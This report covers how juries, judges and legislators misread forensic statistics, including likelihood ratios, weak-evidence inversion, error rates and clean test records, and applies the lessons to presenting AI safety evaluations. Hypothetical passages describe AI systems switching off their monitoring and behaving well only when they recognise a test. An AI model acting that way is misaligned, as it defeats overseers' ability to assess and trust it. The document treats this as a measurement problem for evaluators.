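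They then reconsidered the case with an incriminating result, either DNA on a bathroom tap or a shoeprint on a freshly waxed floor. The expert described the strength of the evidence as either moderate (a ratio of 100) or very strong (a ratio of a million). Although these descriptions were the same for both kinds of evidence, 24.1% of those who read about DNA voted guilty, compared with 9.9% of those who read about a shoeprint.

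Thompson and Newman also compared the participants' answers with their own beliefs about error. Each participant estimated the chance that an innocent man would be incriminated by a coincidental match (C), a false report from the laboratory (L) or planted evidence (P). If a guilty man is certain to match, these estimates imply a likelihood ratio of

1 / [P + C(1 − P) + L(1 − C)(1 − P)]

The part in square brackets is the total chance that an innocent man would be reported as a match. If someone puts the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in a million and each of the other two risks at 1 in 1,000, they should use a ratio of about 500.

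Participants who ticked a box on a 17-step scale, with most steps a factor of ten apart, gave DNA evidence about as much weight as their own estimates implied, but gave shoeprint evidence about 30 times too little. Participants who had to write down odds did much worse. Their median effective ratio, the factor by which the evidence changed their odds, was 1.5, while their own estimates of error implied a median of 98. Starting from odds of 1 to 10, a ratio of 1.5 gives a probability of 13%, and a ratio of 98 gives 91%.

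It isn't clear which answer scale is better. Thompson and Newman prefer the boxes because most people who write their own odds stick to one or two digits, but they concede that the boxes might exaggerate people's beliefs. Morrison and colleagues suspect that some participants picked a position on the list without paying much attention to the numbers. How much people undervalue the evidence is therefore uncertain, especially for DNA. But participants undervalued shoeprints even when they ticked boxes, so the answer scale can't fully explain this.

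Thompson and Newman's explanation is that people also judge how credible a type of evidence is, partly from what they have seen on television and in the news. When the expert said that 1 person in 100 would match the DNA, participants put the chance of a coincidental match at just under 1 in 1,000 on average. They thought a coincidental shoeprint match was more likely than the expert said. The experiment did not measure perceived credibility directly, so their explanation is a plausible guess.

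The fear of overwhelming numbers has some basis, though, because a tiny probability of a coincidental match can distract people from a much larger probability of laboratory error. Thompson and Newman describe an earlier experiment in which people from a county jury pool read about DNA evidence with a 1 in a trillion probability of a coincidental match. They generally gave the evidence about the right weight, but they gave it too much when a laboratory error was fairly likely.

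### Confidence with statistics

Averages can also hide large differences between listeners. In *Statistical inference and forensic evidence*, Kaasa, Peterson and colleagues (2007) gave 295 undergraduates a summary of a murder trial in which the key evidence was a match between samples of bullet lead. Some participants read statistics showing that the match was highly informative, some read statistics showing that it was worthless, and for others its value was unknown. A control group's summary did not mention a match.

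As a group, the students correctly gave considerable weight to the informative match and little or none to the worthless one. But this result came entirely from students who said they were confident in their ability to use statistics. The others gave the match no weight, whether it was informative or worthless. The confident students' weakness was giving more weight than the others to a match of unknown value.

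This evidence concerns confidence, which may differ from skill. Thompson and Newman's participants rated their understanding 6 out of 7 on average, yet nearly two-thirds accepted at least one version of the fallacy about the source of the trace. A legislator who says "I'm good with numbers" may be more willing to use a statistic without being much better at judging it.

### When weak support backfires

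The weak-evidence effect occurs when people take weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it, as some listeners do. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) tested this effect in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, using a summary of a theft trial. In the first of two experiments, 494 participants read incriminating expert evidence of low, moderate or high strength, expressed in either words or numbers.

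The low-strength evidence was a shoeprint with a likelihood ratio of 4.5. When the expert gave the number, participants became slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty, as they should. The official verbal scale translates 4.5 as "weak or limited" support, and participants who read those words became less inclined to think the defendant guilty. Perkins, in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, says that more than half of the participants made this mistake. With stronger evidence, participants treated ratios of 450 and 495,000 as about equally incriminating.

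A likelihood ratio of 4.5 should raise a juror's probability estimate from 20% to 53%, but a juror who inverts the ratio will end up below 20%.

Martire and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2014 that compared four ways of giving low-strength evidence. Morrison and colleagues report how many participants inverted it:

| How the expert expressed the evidence | Participants who inverted it |
|---|---|
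| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line without numbers | 38% |
| Words, with the whole verbal scale | 32% |
| A number | 13% |

Some of these people may not have been paying attention. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, where no expert called the evidence weak, 3.7% of participants lowered their estimate of guilt after very strong incriminating evidence, and 9.9% did so after moderate evidence. Inattention at those rates could explain much of the 13%, but not the 64%.

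It can be sensible to treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it if the speaker is trying to win. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) starts from the idea that a prosecutor will present the strongest evidence available. If that evidence is one witness with a circumstantial story, a juror can infer that nothing better exists, and this inference may count for more than the story itself.

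One experiment used a game in which a judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, have an average length of more than 5 inches. One contestant, who wants the judge to say "longer", can see all the sticks and may reveal one. A 6-inch stick is above the midpoint, so at face value it supports "longer". But if the contestant has revealed the longest stick, the other four are all 6 inches or less, and the average is probably below 5.

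Of the 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. When these people saw weak evidence, their average answer was about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence moved them away from the conclusion it supported. The other 33% did not have this expectation, and their average stayed at 50. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so another difference between the groups could explain the result. Still, it fits Martire's second experiment, with 411 participants, in which people treated weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence but did not treat weak evidence of innocence as evidence of guilt, perhaps because jurors expect stronger evidence from a prosecution expert.

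Strategic reasoning probably explains only part of the inversion. Showing people the full verbal scale halved the rate of inversion, even though it made clear that "weak or limited" was the lowest level of support. If people were reasoning only about what the expert had failed to find, seeing the scale should have made inversion more common. More likely, some of them had taken "weak support" as a criticism of the prosecution's case, and the scale showed them that it still meant support for that case.

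### *R v T*: an appeal court and a shoeprint

Senior judges can also go wrong with likelihood ratios. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a murder conviction that rested partly on marks from a pair of Nike trainers. *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012) sets out the expert's calculation. The expert assumed that the defendant's shoes would almost certainly match if they had made the marks, and then estimated how often other shoes would match:

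1. About 20% of the shoes in a forensic database had the same sole pattern, which gives a ratio of 5.
2. Up to 10% of shoes with that pattern would be about the right size, which gives a ratio of 10.
3. About half would show similar wear, which gives a ratio of 2.
4. The damage to the shoes added almost nothing, so its ratio was 1.

Multiplying these gives 100. The expert looked up this number on the laboratory's verbal scale and told the jury, which never heard the number itself, that there was "moderate" scientific support for the view that the shoes had made the marks.

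A juror who began with odds of 1 to 10 should have ended at 10 to 1, or 91%. It is doubtful that "moderate support" would have had that effect. Thompson and Newman's participants who read the same phrase about a shoeprint had an average effective ratio of about 2, which would take that juror only to 17%. (They were judging guilt, though, not just the source of the print.)

The court found the conviction unsafe, partly for good reasons. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) agrees that the expert should have disclosed the calculation and that the figures given at trial were a problem. Under cross-examination, the expert said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole, of which about 3% were size 11, and that people in the UK had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. These figures suggest that roughly 1 pair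 in 13,000 would match in pattern and size, although they cover different periods. The expert's undisclosed figures implied 1 in 50, which was far better for the defendant.

But the court went further and ruled that footwear experts should not use likelihood ratios at all, because the data were too poor. It preferred experts to say that the shoes "could have made" the marks, and called this more precise than "moderate support". Redmayne and colleagues object that any matching shoe in the world "could have made" them. The phrase doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is, and jurors may assume that an expert wouldn't mention something unimportant.

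The underlying mistake was to treat the likelihood ratio as a formula that only works with good statistics. *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* argues that it is a way of reasoning that doesn't itself depend on databases. Experts who rely on experience still have to compare how probable the match is under each explanation, but they don't show their figures, which makes their errors harder to find. Open University teaching material on the case points out that people could spot a mistake in this expert's work only because the reasoning was explicit.

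The court also objected that the database held only 8,122 shoes, when people in the UK buy about 42 million pairs a year. Redmayne and colleagues reply that opinion polls work well with about 1,000 voters out of tens of millions, if the sample is well chosen. A database of suspects' shoes may be a better comparison than national sales, because the trainers that leave marks at crime scenes aren't the ones most people buy. Redmayne and colleagues add that the court itself commits the prosecutor's fallacy in one paragraph.

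Practice has since moved away from the strictest reading of *R v T*. A later Court of Appeal judgment in the National Archives cited the case but rejected an argument that experts can never evaluate a DNA finding without match statistics. According to the University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty*, the UK's forensic regulator and the European network of forensic laboratories now agree that experts should use a likelihood ratio, a range of ratios or an equivalent phrase.

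### Doubt or misunderstanding?

Low effective ratios may partly reflect justified doubt about the expert's number. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports measured likelihood ratios that are lower than the phrases on published scales imply, and *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* raises the same concern about firearms examiners. A juror who discounts such testimony may be closer to the truth than one who accepts it.

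Doubt and misunderstanding should leave different patterns, however. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance of a false match for reasons the expert's number leaves out, such as a mix-up of samples. Combining that with the five ratios in Ribeiro's experiment gives:

| Stated ratio | Ratio the doubtful juror should use |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 55 | 50 |
| 550 | 262 |
| 5,500 | 458 |
| 550,000 | 500 |

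So a listener with reasonable doubts about the expert would barely distinguish a ratio of 5,500 from one of 550,000, much as participants did. But that listener would still give a ratio of 55 about ten times the weight of a ratio of 5, which participants did not do. Doubt can't easily explain an effective ratio below 10 for DNA evidence, since that would require false matches in more than 1 in 10 innocent cases. And a listener who distrusts a neutral expert should ignore weak evidence rather than count it as support for the opposite conclusion.

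Researchers can also question participants directly to separate doubt from misunderstanding. Thompson and Newman did this in part by asking about error, and found that participants gave shoeprints less weight than their own stated doubts could justify. Morrison and colleagues recommend asking participants, after the evidence, for both the odds they believe and the odds that would follow from accepting the expert's number. A participant who gets the second answer right but gives a lower first answer doubts the evidence, while one who gets the second wrong has misunderstood it. Until researchers routinely ask both questions, it is safest to say that listeners underuse strong evidence and that misunderstanding causes an unknown share of the shortfall.

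A listener who doubts the evidence needs to know how the test was checked, and repeating the number more clearly won't help. If the listener is confused by the number instead, the presenter needs to do the arithmetic for them.

### "Limited evidence" of dangerous AI behaviour

These findings are most likely to apply to AI when an evaluation result has a likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones try to switch off their monitoring in a test. If a new system does so, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and a legislator who thought the system 5% likely to be dangerous should now think it about 19% likely. A report that calls this result "limited evidence of dangerous behaviour" could instead lead the legislator to lower their estimate below 5%.

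Who presents the result probably matters as well. Legislators may assume that a campaigner for regulation has picked the worst result available, and infer that the rest were fine. They may expect a developer to play down any danger, and so treat even limited evidence from the company as a serious admission. A neutral tester can reduce this guesswork by listing every test run, including those that found nothing.

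"Limited" is also ambiguous. It can mean that testers ran only a few trials, or that they ran many and the results only slightly favour the conclusion that the system is dangerous. In the first case, more testing is needed. In the second, that test may not be able to show much more. Report writers should specify which they mean and state the direction and size of the evidence: "dangerous systems do this about 4.5 times as often as safe ones, so this result raises our concern."

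For many AI tests, nobody knows how often unsafe systems would pass, so a pass is much like the bullet match of unknown value in Kaasa's experiment. The experiment suggests that legislators who are comfortable with statistics may be the most likely to give such a pass too much weight, while their less confident colleagues may ignore even a well-validated test. Legislators might also discount AI evaluations, as participants discounted shoeprints, because they lack the reputation of DNA evidence, although no study has tested this.

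Large changes in the evidence may also go unnoticed. Suppose testers improve an evaluation so that the likelihood ratio of a failure rises from 5 to 50. After a failure, a legislator who initially put the risk at 5% should now put it at 72% rather than 21%. Both ratios are below the suspected jump, so the legislator might feel the same mild concern in either case.

We can be less sure that people would miss a tenfold change in a plain risk figure, such as a rise in a system's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000. The experiments in which people's responses barely changed varied the strength of evidence, and most participants saw only one value. People seem to do better when they see two figures side by side. In an experiment that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, only 18% of those who compared two random match probabilities thought that 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than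 1 in 10 million. A tester reporting the higher failure rate could therefore put the old figure next to it and explain what the change means in use. For a system that handles a million tasks a day, failures would rise from 100 a day to 1,000.

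## Error rates and what a clean test record shows

A figure such as 1 failure in 1,000 tasks means little to someone who doesn't know what counted as a failure or how many tasks the testers ran. People also use "error rate" for several different quantities, which can differ enormously for the same test.

### Four meanings of "error rate"

The invented misuse detector from earlier shows how much these quantities can differ. Out of 100,000 sessions, it flagged 95 of the 100 that involved misuse and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

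| Meaning of "error rate" | Value for the detector |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate: the share of harmless sessions it flags | 2% |
| False-negative rate: the share of misuse sessions it misses | 5% |
| The share of its flags that are wrong | 95.5% |
| The chance that it detects something other than misuse | Unknown |

A company could truthfully call any of the first three its error rate. It could also use the share of all sessions that the detector misclassifies, which is 2%. But a detector that never flagged anything would score better on that measure, because it would misclassify only the 100 misuse sessions, or 0.1% of the total.

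Nobody can work out the last row from the counts. If the developers trained and tested the detector on examples in which most misuse came from new accounts, it may have learned only to spot new accounts, as the COVID-19 tools learned to spot children. Its measured error rates would still look excellent.

Which error matters most depends on the decision. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a study in which 226 examiners compared palm prints, with a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. The review attributes this difference to a preference for avoiding false identifications. That preference makes sense in a criminal court because a false identification can convict an innocent person. In an AI safety test where "positive" means dangerous, a false negative is usually worse because it lets a dangerous model pass.

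Even a single type of error can have more than one rate, depending on which decisions are counted. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) criticises a study in which 86 handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers. The examiners wrongly attributed the samples to the same writer 114 times, and the researchers reported a false-positive rate of 3.1%. The 3,713 decisions included cases in which the examiners reached no conclusion, and excluding those raises the rate to 3.6%. Kukucka also objects that the researchers counted only definite judgments as errors, which left out wrong judgments qualified with "probably".

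AI testers face the same choice when runs crash or end without a clear result. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail and 600 crash, the failure rate is 1% of all runs but 2.5% of the runs that finished.

### The largest source of error

Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, argued that courts were focusing on coincidental matches when they should have focused on laboratory error. The jury has only a report of a match, which may be mistaken. A laboratory is usually much more likely to have mislabelled, contaminated or misread a sample than to have found two people who share a DNA profile.

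Suppose the probability of a coincidental match is 1 in a million and the laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 200 comparisons between different people. The chance of a false match is then about 1 in 200, and by Thompson and Newman's formula the likelihood ratio is about 200, not a million. A DNA test that reduced the chance of coincidence to 1 in a billion would leave the ratio at about 200.

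The difference matters most when there is little other evidence. Suppose police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, and before the match the odds that this person is the source are 1 to 1,000. A likelihood ratio of a million would raise the probability to 99.9%, but a ratio of 200 would raise it only to 17%.

Koehler and two colleagues estimated real error rates from proficiency tests, in which laboratories compare samples whose origin the organisers know. Using results from dozens of DNA laboratories between 1988 and 1994, they put the chance of a false match between one in several hundred and one in several thousand. Other estimates that Koehler cites range from 0.08% to 4%. These numbers are too old to describe today's DNA laboratories, but the same arithmetic applies to any test in which one source of error is much larger than the others.

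Some experts testified that false matches were impossible. Koehler suggests that they were thinking only of failures in the technique, whereas most of the mistakes in proficiency tests were human. The National Research Council's 1996 committee argued more persuasively that experts shouldn't combine a general error rate with a match probability, because nobody can reliably determine the probability of error in a particular case. Koehler replies that newlyweds could dismiss the divorce rate in the same way, because every couple has some reason to expect a happy marriage. Every laboratory can also cite favourable features, but they can't all be better than average.

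The committee was right that a general error rate may not fit a particular laboratory, but that rate is still a better starting point than zero. Koehler accepts that a laboratory could use a lower rate if it showed that its methods reduce errors.

Asking the expert about error rates may not help much. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey of 183 forensic examiners by Murrie and colleagues. Some thought a false positive was impossible, and others put the rate in disciplines such as fingerprints as high as 1 in 2. 79% could not name a source for their estimates.

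The largest source of error can also lie outside the laboratory. At O. J. Simpson's murder trial, the defence alleged that police had planted some of the blood. Koehler points out that if a juror thought this 20% likely, the likelihood ratio for Simpson having been in contact with the crime scene could not exceed 1/0.20, or 5, even with testimony that the chance of a coincidental match was one in billions.

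### What judges make of error rates

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to assess whether scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. The court listed the method's "known or potential rate of error" among the factors to consider. Many states have adopted this Daubert test.

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state judges and found that only 4% clearly understood what an error rate was. Federal judges also seem to have relied little on error rates when limiting or excluding expert testimony. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn et al., 2002) asked them about their most recent civil trial with expert witnesses. In 1998, judges had limited or excluded some expert testimony in 41% of these trials, up from 25% in 1991. They chose their reasons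 from a list, most often that the testimony was irrelevant (47%) or the witness unqualified (42%). At most 15% chose an unknown or excessive error rate.

Meixner and Diamond (2014) offer a more favourable interpretation in *The Hidden Daubert Factor*. They argue that a judge who examines whether a method is sound is considering its potential for error, even without mentioning a number. They counted the words judges devoted to each Daubert factor in 208 federal cases. Judges discussed error in this broader sense significantly more often and at greater length than any other factor, and these discussions predicted whether they admitted the evidence. The survey by Krafka and colleagues fits this account, since 18% of judges gave unreliable principles and methods as a reason for exclusion.

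The two findings are compatible because Gatowski's survey tested whether judges understood the concept, while Meixner and Diamond measured what judges wrote about. A judge could be good at spotting a badly designed study and still misread a clean test record. In a 1995 hearing in Virginia, a lawyer asked Koehler about the significance of error rates for "a laboratory that doesn't make errors". Koehler answered that no scientist should accept an error rate of zero. The judge refused to hear about mistakes other laboratories had made in proficiency tests, because there was no evidence that the Virginia laboratory had made any.

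Judges may also get little practice. In a later survey that CSAFE's *Mt. Everest* summarises, judges estimated that 37.4% of their past cases had involved forensic evidence but only 14.7% had included a hearing on whether to admit evidence. (CSAFE is a US research centre for forensic statistics.)

### When disclosing errors raises confidence

Jurors seem to start with too much faith in forensic science. In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, submitted to the New Jersey Supreme Court, Quigley-McBride, Kukucka and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier research that most people think forensic errors are extremely rare. Disclosing an error rate should therefore make jurors more cautious, and in some experiments it does.

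In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 897 online participants a written robbery case in which one piece of forensic evidence linked the defendant to the crime. They varied whether the evidence was a fingerprint or voice comparison, whether the expert declared a match or gave a likelihood ratio, and whether the judge's instructions included error rates. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with fingerprint evidence as with voice evidence.

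For the fingerprint evidence, error rates cut the odds of a guilty vote to about a third of what they were without any qualification. If half the participants would otherwise have voted guilty, that share would fall to about 24%. Error rates had no such effect for the voice comparison. They also made no difference when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio, according to CSAFE's 2020 summary of the experiment.

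Mock jurors also gave less weight to individual examiners who had done badly on a proficiency test, according to Mitchell and Garrett (2019), *The Impact of Proficiency Testing Information and Error Aversions on the Weight Given to Fingerprint Evidence*.

But Nance and Morris (2005), in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, found the opposite effect in a large experiment with members of an Illinois jury pool. Some participants learned that the laboratory's error rate was much higher than the probability of a coincidental match. Where this information had a detectable effect, it made them more willing to convict.

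Both results make sense if people compare the disclosed rate with the one they had assumed. According to *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases*, fingerprint examiners called their evidence infallible for nearly a century, and courts and the public believed them. For someone who assumes almost no errors, any realistic rate is bad news. People who distrust a method may find the same rate reassuring. Take two jurors who both start with odds of 1 to 10 that the suspect is the source, and then hear that the laboratory reports a false match in 1 of 200 cases:

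| False-match rate the juror had assumed | Probability before disclosure | Probability after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 95% |

Both jurors reasoned correctly, although the disclosure moved them in opposite directions. The second juror is plausible, because participants in many DNA experiments changed their beliefs as if false matches occurred in at least 1 in 10 innocent cases. The voice comparison result is harder to explain this way, because if people distrusted the method, a low error rate should have increased guilty votes, unless they didn't believe the rate.

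This explanation is a conjecture, and the experiments differed in other ways. Garrett and colleagues put the error rate in the judge's instructions, where it may have sounded like a warning. An expert who volunteers an error rate, by contrast, may seem more honest. To test the conjecture, researchers would need to ask people what error rate they assume before telling them the real one.

If it is right, disclosing the error rate of an AI safety test could make legislators either more or less confident in the test. Those who think such tests are worthless may come to trust them more, and that wouldn't show that they had misunderstood the error rate. Disclosure is useful if it brings the weight people give the test closer to what it deserves.

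### Zero failures in 300 trials

The Virginia lawyer wrongly treated a laboratory with no known errors as one that makes no errors. Koehler shows that a laboratory with no mistakes in 10 tests could still have a true error rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 clean tests, the upper limit is about 3%.

To calculate this limit, suppose a system fails in a share *p* of all trials. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

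(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It is accurate once there are a few dozen trials. The next table gives the limit for AI systems that never failed in testing.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the record | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
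| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

A system with no failures in 300 trials might still fail 10,000 times in a million uses. That figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, and the true rate could be far lower or zero. A run of 300 trials is too short to distinguish these possibilities. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 97% chance. A clean record therefore favours the better system by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, although the worse one fails ten times as often.

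The standard formula for an error bar is misleading when a system passes every trial. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate as the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, where *s* is the share of trials passed and *n* is the number of trials. With a perfect record, the standard error is zero and the 95% range shrinks to a single point at 100%, so a report that used this formula would appear to show certainty.

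With 1 failure in 300 trials, the formula gives a range from about −0.3% to 1.0%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns researchers against this kind of symmetric error bar in its author checklist. For very low failure rates, testers should use a method designed for small counts.

### What an error bar covers

Under the same checklist, researchers should state which sources of variation their error bars capture. Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool, so the error bar covers only the variation due to which questions were drawn.

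*FrontierMat* (2026) tests five general-purpose AI models on materials science problems and reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked first in 97% of 10,000 resamplings of the problems. Every resampling drew on the same set of problems, so the 97% can't show whether that set leaves out an important part of the work. A listener could easily misread the figure as a 97% chance that this model is the best of the five at materials research.

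Error bars can understate even the sampling error they are meant to show. Many evaluations ask several questions about the same text, and a model that misunderstands the text may get all of them wrong. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

In the same way, repeated trials can make a clean safety record look stronger than it is. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, for 300 trials in total. If the system always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they effectively have 30 trials, and the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is about 10%, not 1%.

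Grading also introduces errors. *SlackBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on collaborative software projects, uses another AI model to grade many of the answers. When people checked 264 of that model's verdicts, they agreed with 95.8%, which means they disagreed with about 11. That error rate may be acceptable for comparing agents whose scores are far apart, but it would be a serious problem in a safety test for rare failures.

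Suppose an AI system fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the grader misjudges 4% of failures and 4% of successes. It will catch nine or ten of the real failures and wrongly flag about 40 of the other runs, for a reported failure rate of 4.9%. The usual 95% range around that figure is 3.6% to 6.2%, which doesn't include the true rate of 1%. More runs would narrow the range but leave it centered near 4.9%. As with the DNA laboratory, the larger source of error determines how far the result can be trusted, and here that source is the grader. People could check the flagged runs by hand, but they would also need to check a sample of the others to find failures the grader missed.

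The difficulty of the cases can matter even more. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite one fingerprint study with an error rate below 1%, and another with rates of 15.9% and 18.1% for prints from different people that looked very similar. They add that searches of large databases make such lookalikes more common in real casework. Each rate may be accurate for the prints studied, so a court needs to know which study resembles the case before it. Likewise, a legislature needs to know whether the tasks used to test an AI system were easier than those a company plans to use it for.

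### Average and consistent performance

Most evaluations report a system's average success rate. People who depend on the system may care more about whether it succeeds every time. If a system has a 97% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding four times in a row and a 54% chance of succeeding twenty times in a row.

Another system with the same 97% average might always fail on the same 3 tasks in 100 and succeed on the rest. Its users could learn to avoid those tasks, whereas users of the first system could not predict when it would fail.

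*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On single tries, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model got credit for a group only if it answered every variant correctly on every repeat, their average fell to 86%.

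The researchers deliberately built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how consistently these models handle everyday tasks. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which many uses of AI don't require. The questions also tested ability, not safety. Still, the gap between the two scores shows that a model can have a high average score and answer inconsistently, and the same could be true on a safety test.

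For misuse, the relevant number may be the chance of at least one failure over many attempts. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. A legislator who hears "99% refusal rate" may think the safeguard stops 99% of attackers, which would be true only if each gave up after one attempt.

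### A model that recognises the test

Forensic examiners may work differently when they know they are being tested. Quigley-McBride and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt published error rates, along with the unusually clear samples in many studies. An AI model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, and an error bar can't account for that. If the model behaves well only when it detects a test, more trials of the same kind will lengthen the clean record and narrow the error bar without changing how the model behaves in use.

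Koehler's reasoning about planted blood shows how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe model always passes a long safety test, and that an unsafe one has a 20% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout. At least 20% of unsafe models will then pass, whether the test has 3,000 trials or 3 million, so the likelihood ratio of a pass in favour of safety can't exceed 1/0.20, or 5. A regulator who thought a model 20% likely to be unsafe should still think it about 5% likely to be unsafe after a perfect record. If unsafe models had a 50% chance of recognising the test, that probability would be 11%.

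The 20% is a judgment, but testers can look for evidence about it. Some forensic laboratories use blind proficiency tests, which mix realistic fake cases into the ordinary workload so that examiners don't know which ones are tests. Koehler considers these more informative than tests that examiners know about. AI testers could hide test tasks among ordinary ones and compare the failure rate with the rate in an open test. If the model fails more often on the hidden tasks, the open test has understated the risk. Matching rates are reassuring only if the model couldn't recognise the hidden tasks as tests.

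## Expert confidence and disagreement among experts

Legislators and judges usually can't check whether an AI model recognised that it was being tested, or whether a forecaster has good grounds for a 5% estimate. They have to decide how far to believe the expert, and an expert's manner is much easier to observe than the quality of their methods.

### A probability, confidence in it and manner

The probability an expert gives for a risk, how sure the expert is of that figure, and how sure the expert sounds are three separate things. A nervous witness may have excellent evidence for a 5% estimate that a fluent witness only guessed.

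Suppose two testers both put an AI system's failure rate at 5%. One saw 50 failures in 1,000 runs, and the other saw 1 in 20. They then both watch the same 20 additional runs, and the system fails in 5 of them. If each tester adds these to the earlier runs, the first estimate rises to 55 in 1,020, or 5.4%, and the second rises to 6 in 40, or 15%. A legislator who heard only "5%" from each tester would not know that one estimate could triple after 20 more runs.

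Listeners may also mistake a low probability for low confidence. An expert can be very sure that one risk is about 5% and have little idea whether another is nearer 20% or 80%.

### When listeners learn the expert's record

In *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality* (Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster, 2009), mock jurors watched an expert give sentencing testimony in a manner that conveyed low, medium or high confidence. They found the testimony most credible at the medium level, but the expert's confidence had no significant effect on the sentences they chose. A manner that improves an expert's credibility ratings may therefore not change the decision.

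People judge confidence differently once they can compare it with accuracy. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) gave participants testimony from witnesses who were either sure or unsure of a detail. Participants initially found the confident witnesses more credible. When the detail turned out to be wrong, the confident witnesses lost more credibility than the unsure ones, and could end up less credible overall. Participants seemed to be judging witnesses by their calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

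Judging speakers by their calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches their accuracy, takes some mental effort. In a 2011 study by Tenney and colleagues, adults relied on calibration less while doing a second task, and children aged five and six did not use it at all. Committee members preparing their next question while a witness speaks may have the same difficulty, although the study did not test legislators.

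In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied how easily participants could find out how accurate an adviser had been. When participants saw the record, confidence helped accurate advisers, but participants gave confident, inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings. When the record was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's record, so they could be less likely to discover that a confident adviser was inaccurate.

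Nobody at a hearing can check a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 against the outcome. If these results carry over, the witness who sounds surest has an advantage. But many witnesses have also made shorter-range forecasts, such as what score AI will reach on a test by a certain year. Committee staff could look these up before the hearing and give them to members even if nobody asks.

### Categorical and qualified testimony

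Fingerprint examiners have traditionally declared that a print does or does not come from a particular person. In *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018) tested whether examiners who give a probability instead are less convincing. They used a robbery case and a nationally representative sample of US adults eligible for jury service.

Some participants read that an examiner had found a categorical match, and others read a probabilistic conclusion in wording from the US Defense Forensic Science Center. Participants gave similar estimates of the chance that the defendant had left the prints and committed the crime for a strong probabilistic match as for a categorical one. They gave lower estimates when the probabilistic evidence was weaker, but otherwise did not distinguish between different match probabilities.

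More cautious wording from an expert may do little to change jurors' judgments. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, ran two online experiments with about 200 people for each version of a criminal case. Participants convicted more often when the examiner declared a match between the bullet and the defendant's gun. The experiments also tested more cautious wordings, including some that judges had required in real cases. Most of these changed neither the conviction rate nor participants' estimates of the chance that the gun had fired the bullet. Only the most limited wording, that the examiner "cannot exclude" the gun, lowered both.

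Cross-examination did not change these results, which is discouraging because the legal system relies on it to expose weak evidence. However, the participants decided alone, and a skilled lawyer with an opposing expert might do better. Specific figures seem to work better than cautious phrases, since disclosing error rates reduced guilty votes in the earlier fingerprint experiment by Garrett, Crozier and Grady.

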